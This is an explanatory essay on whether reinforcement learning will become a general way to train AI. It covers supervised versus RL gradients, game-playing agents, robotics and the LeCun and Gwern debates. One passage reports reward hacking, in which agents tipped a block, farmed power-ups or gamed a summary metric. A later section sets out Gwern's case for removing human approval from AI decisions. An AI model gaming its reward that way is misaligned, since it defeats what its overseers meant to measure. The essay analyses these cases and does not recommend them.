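# Whether reinforcement learning will stay a specialised tool or become a general way to train AI

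## The question, and how supervised and reinforcement learning differ

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Supervised learning, a more widely used branch of machine learning, trains a system to reproduce a given correct output for each input. RL produced the famous game-playing programs of the 2010s. Learning to predict text, a close relative of supervised learning, produced the language models behind today's chatbots, and developers now train those models with RL as well. For about a decade, researchers have disagreed over whether RL will stay a special tool for games, robots and simulators or whether every general AI system will need it.

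The answer matters to anyone forecasting AI. A system that learns by imitation is likely to be strongest where people have left plenty of records of good work. RL can in principle be used wherever someone can score a result, including on jobs that nobody yet does well. Imitation needs data, while RL needs the computing power to run a model through many attempts, and often a simulator or a test suite to run them in. Training that scores outcomes over long chains of actions is also a more direct way to build an agent, a system that works towards a goal through many steps without a person directing each one.

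In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with the correct output, such as a photograph with the label "otter". In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich describe the aim as predicting correct outputs for new inputs drawn from the same source as the training examples. Self-supervised prediction works the same way, but nobody has to label the data. If the next word of a sentence is hidden, for example, that word is the correct answer. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage in making a language model, is self-supervised. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues the training on a smaller set of worked examples.

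RL is for cases where nobody can supply the right answer but somebody can judge an attempt. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a person walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The display shows how good the signal is at the current spot but not where to go, so the walker has to try different places, including bad ones, and remember the good ones for next time. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it is now usually a neural network. The reward is the number that scores an action or a whole attempt. A rollout is one complete attempt, and the environment is the setting in which the system acts, including its tasks and scoring. Rewards can come from a game's rules, from a program that checks an answer, or from a model of people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

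### Three differences that are easy to run together

Supervised and reinforcement learning differ partly in where the training data come from. In supervised learning, the examples exist before training starts. RL is typically on-policy, meaning the current model generates the attempts it learns from. (Off-policy learning uses data from another source.) According to the blog post *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, the most important simplification in supervised learning is that the information the learner gets does not depend on its behaviour. Developers can therefore reuse the data, and the learner does not need to explore. Fixed data also have a drawback, which Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains with chess. A novice who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions a novice rarely reaches. Once the novice makes a mistake the grandmaster would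 never make, the lessons no longer apply and the errors accumulate.

Supervised and reinforcement learning also differ in what the feedback contains. A label gives the right answer whatever the model guessed, whereas a reward only rates the guess. A chess player who learns only by playing finds out at the end that they lost, but not which move was responsible.

Another difference is whether an action changes what comes next. A program's label for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph, whereas a chess move changes every later position. Text generation is like chess in this respect, since each token a model writes becomes part of what it reads before writing the next one. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a language model in reinforcement learning terms, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

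Textbook supervised learning and textbook RL are opposites in all three respects, so people treat the three as a single difference. Real methods mix features of both. In on-policy distillation, for example, a small model writes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model grades every token.

| Training method | Who produces the outputs | Feedback | Does an output change what the model meets next in training? |
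|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly human writers | The right next token | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Experts or another model | The right next token | No |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | A teacher's grade for each token | Yes |
| Image labelling with a reward | The model itself | Right or wrong | No |
| RL on a multi-step task | The model itself | Often one score at the end | Yes |

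### "The sky is", under both methods

Supervised training of a language model minimises the cross-entropy loss, which *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes out token by token:

$$L(\theta) = -\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\big), \qquad \text{where } p_t = \pi_\theta(y^*_t \text{ given } x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights and π_θ for the policy those weights define. The prompt is x, and y* is the correct response, made of T tokens. Each p_t is the probability the model gives to the t-th correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct response a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

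RL maximises the average reward, J(θ). Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, set its gradient beside the supervised one in the same symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

This is the basic policy gradient. ∇_θ is the direction in which to change the weights. The response y has no star now because the model drew it from its own policy, and r(x, y) is the reward it earned. E is an average over prompts and the model's own responses. The model produces a response, and the algorithm works out which change to the weights would make that response more likely, then multiplies the change by the reward. In practice, developers usually replace the raw reward with an advantage, the amount by which an attempt beat the average, so that poor attempts become less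 likely.

Suppose an untrained model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each equally probable, and is given the prompt "The sky is" from a text that continues with "blue". Under supervised learning, the loss is −log(0.00001), about 11.5 in natural logarithms, and a single update raises the probability of "blue" and lowers that of the other 99,999 tokens. Under RL, the model draws a token at random, say "cupboard", and the scorer returns 0. The basic formula multiplies the update by this reward, so nothing changes. The model will need 100,000 draws on average to draw "blue". When it does, the reward is 1 and the update is identical to the supervised one.

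So if p is the probability of the right answer, the RL gradient is on average p times the supervised gradient. For the untrained model that makes it 100,000 times weaker. For a pretrained model that already says "blue" half the time, the handicap is a factor of two. This is a large part of why developers apply RL to language models after pretraining and not in place of it. (A pass/fail score also carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt.)

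The two methods also lead to different word probabilities. If 60% of the texts have "blue" as the next word and 5% have "falling", average cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces those percentages. A policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring word, even if that word is rare in the texts. The reward could be based on accuracy or rhyme, so RL can train for qualities that copying the texts does not target.

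### Why "every problem is an RL problem" settles little

Barto and Dietterich note that any supervised task can be converted into an RL task by turning the loss into a reward, with smaller losses giving larger rewards. They add that it is unclear why anyone would want to do this, since the new problem is harder. The conversion does not in general work in reverse, because a set of scores does not contain the best answer.

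Image classification is the simplest example of converting a supervised task into a reinforcement learning (RL) task. The photograph is the situation, naming a class is the only action, and the reward is 1 for the right name and 0 otherwise. With a pass/fail reward, the average reward is the probability of success, p, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so standard RL maximises p, while supervised learning maximises log p. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) compared the two on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an untrained network has a success rate of about 0.1%. Cross-entropy training, the supervised method, improved steadily. REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, stayed flat however many guesses per image it got, and after 1,500 steps its success probability was still below 0.3%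 on the images they checked.

Step size may explain some of that failure. The team tried learning rates up to ten times the one they settled on, which would not make up for a gradient a thousand times too small. But no single step size could restore the balance between easy and hard images, and the team's remedy suggests that this balance matters a lot. They divided the sum of the updates by the number of correct guesses instead of the total number of guesses, which in effect multiplies the gradient for an image by (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p, where T is roughly the number of guesses. At p = 0.001 and 1,024 guesses, the multiplier is about 640, against 1 for plain RL and 1,000 for cross-entropy. With at least that many guesses per image, the modified RL came close to matching supervised training, which uses one label per image. The experiment also starts from an untrained network, the worst case for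 RL. The team found that REINFORCE does produce usable gradients on a pretrained language model, though weak ones on hard problems.

Supervised learning can also be described as RL, at least in theory. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* treats supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a policy gradient computed on a fixed dataset, with the advantage set to 1 for every correct token. Wu and colleagues rewrite the supervised gradient as an RL gradient with a reward of 1 for matching the expert's response exactly and an extra weight of 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that response. They consider this weight a defect because it becomes huge when p is small, which makes training overfit to unusual wording. Fine-tuning with the weight cancelled token by token raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, from 15.9 to 31.6 on five benchmarks, while ordinary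 SFT raised it to 18.0.

Tajwar and colleagues improved RL by adding a weight of roughly 1/p, and Wu and colleagues improved supervised learning by removing the same weight. The two results are probably compatible, because p means something different in each. In the RL result, p is the chance of reaching a correct answer by any route, so a low value marks a hard problem that deserves attention. In the supervised result, it is the chance of one particular wording, so a low value may only mean that the expert writes differently from the model. Knowing that both methods fit one formula would not have been enough to work out which change to make, or where.

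"RL" can mean the problem of finding behaviour that earns as much reward as possible, which is so broad that almost any task fits it. It can also mean a family of techniques for that problem, such as policy gradients, methods that estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, and methods that plan with a model of the environment. A developer can also tackle the problem without these techniques, for example by sampling many solutions, throwing away the wrong ones and running ordinary supervised training on the rest. Gilbert, in *Three seasons of RL*, a 2023 essay written with Nathan Lambert, adds a third usage, RL as a metaphor for general intelligence, and blames the mixture of meanings for confusion about whether the field was making progress. Because the problem already covers almost any task, a forecast that RL will "take over" is informative only if it is about how often developers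 will train models on their own scored attempts.

### Four things "general" could mean

"Niche" and "general" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, RL could use most of the computing budget and still teach skills that don't transfer to other tasks.

The most literal reading of the question is about the range of tasks on which RL beats the alternatives. Testing this requires comparisons in which rival methods get the same starting model and a similar budget, and the answer may well depend on the model as much as the task. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) conclude that sparse rewards for whole attempts are most useful on models that can explore and discover better behaviour, while detailed supervision from a teacher is better for compressing that behaviour.

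RL's share of training compute is easier to quantify, at least for companies that publish it. It measures how much developers are willing to spend on RL but not how much they gain from it, because an inefficient method can use a large share of compute and a short RL stage can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

One broadly capable agent made without RL would refute the claim that general agents require it. Gilbert and Lambert hypothesised that robots and other embodied agents trained only on stored data would not truly generalise. That hypothesis is about who produces the data. It doesn't imply that agents need RL, because an agent could collect its own experience and learn from it by prediction, without any reward. It can also be unclear whether an agent was made without RL, because a model trained to imitate an RL-trained teacher has never received a reward itself but may owe its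 skill to the teacher's rewards.

The last question is transfer, or whether what RL teaches carries over to tasks outside the training set. If training on mathematics problems improves only mathematics, developers must build rewards for each field separately, and RL stays a collection of specialised tools even if it works in every field. If the habits it teaches, such as checking one's work, also help in law or medicine, training in a few fields where answers can be scored could be enough. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) separates a model's performance on the task it trained for from the general abilities it had acquired in pretraining, which is a slightly different test. A method can preserve those abilities without adding to them, so a good result shows that RL did little damage, which is a weaker finding than transfer.

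## Agents trained from scratch in games and on robots, 2013 to now

Video and board games suit RL unusually well. The rules define the reward, and researchers can easily replay a game millions of times. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the London company DeepMind trained a neural network on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. They gave the network only the screen image, the score, the signal that a game had ended and the list of possible actions. It outperformed earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

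### How the Atari agent learned

The policy gradient adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The Atari agent instead used Q-learning. For a situation s and an action a, its network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward still to come if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes moves at random so that it can discover actions it has underrated.

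Nobody can tell the network the true value of a move, so it learns from its own later estimates. After each move, the algorithm computes a target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward the move earned, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less (0.99 in the 2015 version). Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 5. The agent moves left, scores 1 point and reaches a situation where the network's highest estimate for any move is 6. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the update raises the estimate for "left" towards 6.94. Over many updates, the value of a reward spreads back to the moves that led to it.

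This resembles supervised learning with a number as the label, except that the labels change as the network learns, which can make training unstable. The data also change with the agent's behaviour. If the agent starts moving left more often, most of its new data will come from the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by storing the latest million frames in a replay memory and training on random samples from it. The samples mix old and new behaviour, so the agent learns off-policy.

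In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues added a second copy of the network to compute the targets and updated it only occasionally. They trained the agent on 49 games, for about 38 days of playing time per game. On 29 of them, it scored more than 75% as well as a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In Breakout, the agent learned to tunnel through the side of a brick wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it. It did badly at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires much longer plans.

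### AlphaGo and its search

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, started with human examples. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the team first trained a network to predict experts' moves and then improved it with a policy gradient. A separate network learned to predict the winner from a given position. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

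AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. Its single network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner. Before every move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation favours moves that have led to good positions so far, as well as moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into its estimate for every move that led there. The program is then more likely to play the moves that the search visited most, which are usually much stronger than the move the network ranked first.

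The search can therefore teach the network. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the training loss is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where z is the actual winner (+1 or −1), v is the network's forecast, π_a is the search's probability for move a, and p_a is the network's. The last term is the cross-entropy loss from supervised learning, with the search supplying the labels instead of a human expert. AlphaGo Zero counts as RL because the program generated its own games and learned from who won them, but the weight update itself is an imitation step.

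AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A longer run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict expert moves. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. This is one of the cleanest comparisons between imitation and RL, and RL clearly won. However, RL had a perfect simulator, because a program that knows the rules of Go can work out exactly what position any move leads to. Search also mattered after training. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the larger AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is slightly below the rating of the 2015 AlphaGo.

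### Why self-play suits RL

Plain RL failed on ImageNet because an untrained classifier hardly ever earns a reward. An untrained Go player that faces a copy of itself wins half its games, because its opponent is just as bad. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the chance of winning stays near one half.

A win-or-lose reward is most useful when the chance of winning, p, is close to 0.5. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster gets the same score whatever they try, so they can't learn from the scores which of their moves were better. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and is only about 0.01 when p = 0.01. A result carries an average of one bit of information when p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when p = 0.01. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes the same point about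 pass/fail tasks in general.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training opponents in a card game. A learner that practised only against a scripted strategy called Smart later won 29.9% of its games against Smart. A learner that practised against its current self won 32.5% of its games against Smart, and one that practised against older copies of itself won 28.8%. The gaps are small, but practising against the test opponent surprisingly gave no advantage.

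Agents trained by self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes agents that forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves, much as a rock-paper-scissors player could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back. This was a serious problem in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players run an economy and command armies they can only partly see. To train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues built a league of agents (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The main agents played against past and present members of the league, most often those they struggled to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

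AlphaStar's league had 12 agents, each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips. The final versions ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Each agent in an earlier version of AlphaStar had up to 200 years of playing time, according to bit-tech.

AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human games, which alone put them above 84% of players. In a smaller test, Vinyals and colleagues trained an agent without human data, and it reached a rating of only 149, compared with 418 for the easiest opponent built into the game. They explain that an agent that fights well with ground troops will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft effectively. So self-play keeps the opponent at the right level, but it does not guarantee that the agent will discover better strategies.

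OpenAI worked on another team game, Dota 2. Its first bot played only the early part of the game, in one-against-one matches where both sides used the same character. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an extended version, OpenAI Five, that played five against five, still with a limited choice of characters. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG.

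### General methods, specialised players

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called the Atari system the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent that could be trained end to end on many tasks. They imagined similar technology planning a backpacking trip through Europe. The learning method was general, since the same architecture and settings worked across 49 games. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so a network that had mastered Boxing had no training in Breakout. AlphaStar also had a separate main agent for each of StarCraft's three races.

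Training one network per game was partly a design choice, so it is weak evidence that RL cannot produce a generalist. Tests that make small changes to a familiar game are stronger evidence. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes an experiment in which pairs of agents learned laser tag together. When the researchers matched agents from training runs that differed only in their random seed, the agents no longer played properly. In another study, which Irpan worked on, a policy trained to play a simple mathematical game against a perfect opponent did worse against an imperfect one.

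Training an agent on one Atari game may have made it harder for the agent to learn another. Ord writes that this was usually the case, but cites no study. He argues more broadly that RL makes systems better at particular tasks without widening the range of tasks they can do.

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was an early attempt to train a single general agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. The platform turned games, websites and other software into RL environments with a shared interface, in which the agent saw the pixels of a remote desktop and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse. Clark (2016), in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI*, took the effort OpenAI had put into Universe as a sign that competition in AI would be more about environments and computing power than fixed datasets.

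OpenAI's Universe launched with about a thousand environments, but only 100 of its 1,000 Flash games had reward functions. OpenAI had to build a text-recognition model to read scores off the screen. RL worked on Pong and several racing games. It failed on some browser tasks because the agent rarely found a reward by chance, while supervised imitation of human demonstrations succeeded on those tasks.

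Irpan had heard that Universe was too difficult for anyone to get much done. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the project's web-browsing agents, later told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that it had come far too early. He said that an agent clicking at random almost never earns a reward, and that developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models that can already interpret what is on the screen. On this view, Universe failed because its agents started without that ability, so its failure is weak evidence about whether RL can train a general agent from a better starting point.

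### Irpan's case against deep RL

Irpan, who was working on robotics at Google, believed deep RL would eventually succeed. But Irpan told people who asked that RL couldn't solve their problem, and thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

One complaint was that RL needed too much experience. Rainbow, an improved version of the Atari agent, took about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match the human score on the median game. Most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. Some simple tasks with simulated robots took up to 10 million steps, even when the software supplied the exact position of every joint. Other methods also often worked better. A standard tree search that used the game emulator to look ahead easily beat the original Atari agent, although Irpan accepted that this was not a fair comparison.

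Another problem was reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and it learned to tip the block over. In a boat-racing game, an agent collected power-ups instead of finishing the race because they earned more points. Salesforce researchers used RL to raise their text summaries' score on an automatic metric. The score rose but the summaries were poor, and the company chose a different model. Rewarding only complete success prevents some of these tricks, but the agent may then never earn a reward.

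Results also varied a lot between runs with the same settings. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the easiest standard tasks, and three of the runs failed. When a supervised learning program does no better than chance, its developer can be fairly sure that there is a bug. When an RL agent fails, the cause could be a bug, a bad setting or bad luck. Irpan quotes a comment by Karpathy that RL is harder to get working than supervised learning.

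Irpan's list of what the successes had in common is probably the most useful part of the essay. Success was more likely with almost unlimited experience, a simplified problem, self-play, and a reward that came often and was hard to cheat. Go had nearly all of these features, but most commercial problems had few of them, and Irpan could find only two real uses of deep RL in products or operations, both at Google.

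Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of these problems. Some methods now needed less data, some learned from stored data, and others replaced a hand-written reward with people's preferences. But each problem had its own method, and no single method handled all of them reliably. Irpan had also suggested using RL only to fine-tune a system that had already learned by another method, as in the first AlphaGo. That turned out to be a good guess about how RL would be used with both language models and robots.

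### Robots: simulation for walking, imitation for hands

Walking meets most of Irpan's conditions. A physics simulator can supply as much practice as training needs, and speed and balance are easy to score. Developers train a controller in simulation, vary the friction and terrain so that it cannot depend on one setting, and then run it on a real robot. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. They trained a controller for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in about twenty, and transferred the results to a real robot.

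By comparison, Irpan estimated that training DeepMind's simulated parkour runners in 2017 took 6,400 processor-hours. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but much of the speed-up came from producing experience faster rather than from needing less of it. Irpan had used Boston Dynamics as an example of how far a robotics company could get without RL, but by 2024 it was using RL in the walking controller of its four-legged robot, Spot.

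Handling objects is harder to simulate, especially when they are cloth, cables or tight-fitting parts. It also covers a wide range of tasks, and each may need its own reward. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. The hand succeeded 60% of the time on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% on the hardest ones.

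For many of these tasks, it is easier for a person to steer the robot by remote control and record what happens. Most recent systems for handling objects therefore start with imitation. Many use a vision-language-action model, a network trained first on images and text, then on recordings of people operating robots. Imitation is weak when a slightly misplaced grip leads to a situation that the recordings do not cover. The robot can fill that gap by learning from its own attempts.

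Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms on jobs such as assembling furniture and inserting computer parts. A person first demonstrated each task. The robot then practised while the person stepped in to correct it, and an image classifier decided whether each attempt had succeeded. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, success rates were close to 100%, about twice the average for policies trained by imitation, and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast. This was far less practice than the 38 days of play for a single Atari game, but the robots had help from demonstrations, corrections and a pretrained vision network.

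The company Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a much broader model in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). Its robots attempted tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, with some corrections from people. A second network estimated whether each action had brought the task closer to completion than expected. The developers then trained the model on both good and bad actions, labelled as such, and instructed it to produce good ones when it controlled the robots. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

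In both projects, RL made a robot faster and more reliable at particular jobs. Luo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, and Physical Intelligence specialised its general model for each application. That model's breadth came mainly from pretraining and demonstrations. These results support a large role for RL in robotics, but they don't show that a robot can learn one job by practising another.

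### Solving a simulator or learning on the job

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that RL papers often confuse two uses of simulators. Some researchers want the best possible solution to the simulator itself, such as the strongest Go player or a good design for a treatment plant. AlphaGo Zero, for example, could practise for millions of games before anyone judged it. Others use the simulator as a cheap stand-in for the setting where an agent will have to learn after deployment, such as a factory where a robot's mistakes cost money and there is no second factory to practise in.

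| | Solving a simulator | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the environment | As many as the computer can run | One |
| Returning to an earlier situation | Allowed at any time | Impossible, unless someone physically resets the scene |
| Cost of a bad action in training | Only computing time | Real damage or lost reward |
| Usual measure of success | The best policy found | Reward earned while learning |

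A training run can produce a good agent and still fail if performance during training matters. Vandergrift and colleagues show an agent whose performance rises and then falls. Someone solving a simulator can save the best version and ignore the decline. If the agent is learning while it controls the chemicals in a water plant, the decline and every experimental dose affect the real plant.

They also tested PQN, a fast relative of the Atari agent's algorithm, on a simplified Atari game. It learned quickly with 128 copies of the game running at once, but much more slowly with one copy, and the researchers had to change its settings to recover the lost performance. An engineer who chose PQN for its published speed could therefore find it much slower on real equipment. In a separate test, starting some practice runs from random positions led to a better final policy, even after the random starts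 had stopped. Researchers who are trying to solve a simulator lose performance for no reason if they avoid such tricks.

Go-Explore, a 2021 Atari system, returned to chosen points in a game to explore from there, which some critics called cheating. Vandergrift and colleagues think this method is legitimate if the aim is to solve Atari games, but makes the result a poor guide to learning in the real world. Dreamer, a more recent agent that plays Minecraft, is harder to judge by this standard. It learns its own model of its environment, as a robot would have to, instead of planning with the game itself, but it trains on 64 copies of the game.

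Walking robots combine both settings, since most of their learning happens in simulation before they move to the real world. Vandergrift and colleagues set this case aside, but note that better methods for solving simulators could help with the simulation stage. They also consider the objection that everyone already knows RL does worse in the real world. They reply that better algorithms may reduce problems such as slow learning and incomplete information, but no algorithm will let a deployed agent make extra copies of its environment.

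## The dispute over whether general AI needs reward-trained agents, 2016–2023

Researchers who argued about what general AI would require often merged two claims. The first is that the most useful AI systems will act as agents, carrying out decisions instead of advising the people who make them. The second is that RL is needed to train those systems. Either claim can be true without the other. A car that learned to steer from recordings of human drivers acts in the world, although it never received a reward. RL can also train systems that aren't agents, such as an image classifier that gets a pass/fail reward for naming pictures but doesn't act on the names.

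### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in a 2016 lecture at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Unsupervised learning, which here meant predicting parts of unlabelled data, was the bulk of the cake. Supervised learning was the icing and RL was the cherry, as Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning* recounts. LeCun (2019) renamed the bulk of the cake "self-supervised learning".

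In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated that RL provides a few bits of feedback for some training samples, supervised learning provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and video prediction provides millions. He also reasoned that a large network needs a lot of information to set its weights. He cited neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that a brain has about 10^14 connections and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, which leaves about 100,000 connections to set per second. Only the senses deliver information at that rate, so LeCun concluded that a general system must learn most of what it knows by prediction.

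These figures measure how much information a video contains, not how much of it is worth learning. Most of the bits in a film of a tree describe the exact position of leaves, and LeCun warned on his slide that the bits are unreliable. A system can also learn a lot from a few bits of reward when a simulator is available. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games gave it at most 4.9 million bits about who won, which on LeCun's scale is no more than the information in a few video clips. The rules of Go and the program's search supplied the rest of what it learned from. LeCun's cake analogy is therefore a good argument about where a system's knowledge will come from, but it is not a good way to measure how much RL can change what the system does with that knowledge.

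LeCun argued that RL without a predictive model worked in games but not in the real world. In the abstract of his 2016 NeurIPS lecture, *Predictive Learning*, he described such models as a necessary part of planning and of RL itself. He was not arguing against agents, since his 2017 design was itself an agent, with a model of the world, a component that proposes actions and an objective to pursue.

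LeCun favoured model-predictive control instead. The system predicts what a sequence of actions would lead to, computes how far that is from the goal, and adjusts the sequence until the predicted result is good enough. In one of LeCun's examples, a system travelling from New York to Paris would first plan to reach the airport and then work out how to find a taxi. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes LeCun's aim of building machines whose behaviour comes from "intrinsic objectives" rather than external rewards. Minimising a cost is close to maximising a reward, but LeCun wanted the system to do it without learning by trial and error.

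At the same conference in 2022, LeCun advised researchers to abandon RL. In Analytics India Magazine's *Imagine a World Without Reinforcement Learning*, he said that some RL was inevitable but that the aim should be to minimise its use. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, said developers should use RL only when a plan does not produce the predicted result, to correct either the world model or the critic, the component that estimates future costs. How often that happens depends on how accurate a model can become by watching, and it could be routine for robots that handle cloth or tight-fitting parts.

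### Gwern's case for agents

In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell suggested that advanced AI could take the form of a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a person decides whether to drive it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will outcompete them commercially.

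The commercial argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a process gets when one of its steps speeds up. Suppose a decision takes two seconds, one for the software and one for the person who approves it. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the decision still takes 1.01 seconds, so it is only about twice as fast. Removing the person would then make it another 101 times faster, whereas with the old software it would only have doubled the speed. The better the software gets, the more its owner gains by letting it act alone. If competitors care about speed, some will do this, and the rest will come under pressure to follow.

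Accuracy can also favour letting a program act on its own. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and the person picked among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

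This argument is strong for fast, repetitive decisions with easily measured results, but weaker when one bad decision could be ruinous. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. A firm can also keep people in charge without making them approve every step. For example, its software might place trades in microseconds within limits that staff set each morning.

The commercial argument also has little to do with RL. The chess programs that overtook their human partners in the 2000s relied mainly on search and hand-written rules for judging positions. They could act alone because they played well enough, whatever method had made them good.

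Gwern's argument about intelligence is closer to the second claim. Some data and some computations are more useful than others, so a system that chooses among them can learn more from the same amount of each. Choosing is a kind of action, so Gwern concludes that agents will be better even at tasks that seem to involve only prediction.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount a learner needs. Suppose a chemical becomes unsafe at some unknown dose between 1 and 1,000 units. A learner that receives test results for random doses needs on the order of a thousand of them to find the exact threshold. A learner that can choose the doses needs only about ten, because it can test the middle dose, discard half the range, and repeat. Gwern also points out that Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to a strategy so poor that no human in the data tried it.

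But a system can make choices without RL. It can follow a fixed rule, such as the halving strategy, or learn to choose through another kind of training. Gwern's first example of an internal action is attention, the mechanism by which a network emphasises some parts of its input, and language models learn it through ordinary training on prediction errors. RL is more useful for all-or-nothing choices, such as which record to fetch from an external memory, because a small change to the network's weights may not change the result. Even there, Gwern notes, researchers sometimes find a way to use ordinary training instead.

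### What the superset proof proves

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it behaves like a tool. It can therefore match the tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. If T is the set of policies available to a tool, A is the set available to an agent, and V(π) is how well a policy π performs, then

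$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi) \qquad \text{because } T \subseteq A$$

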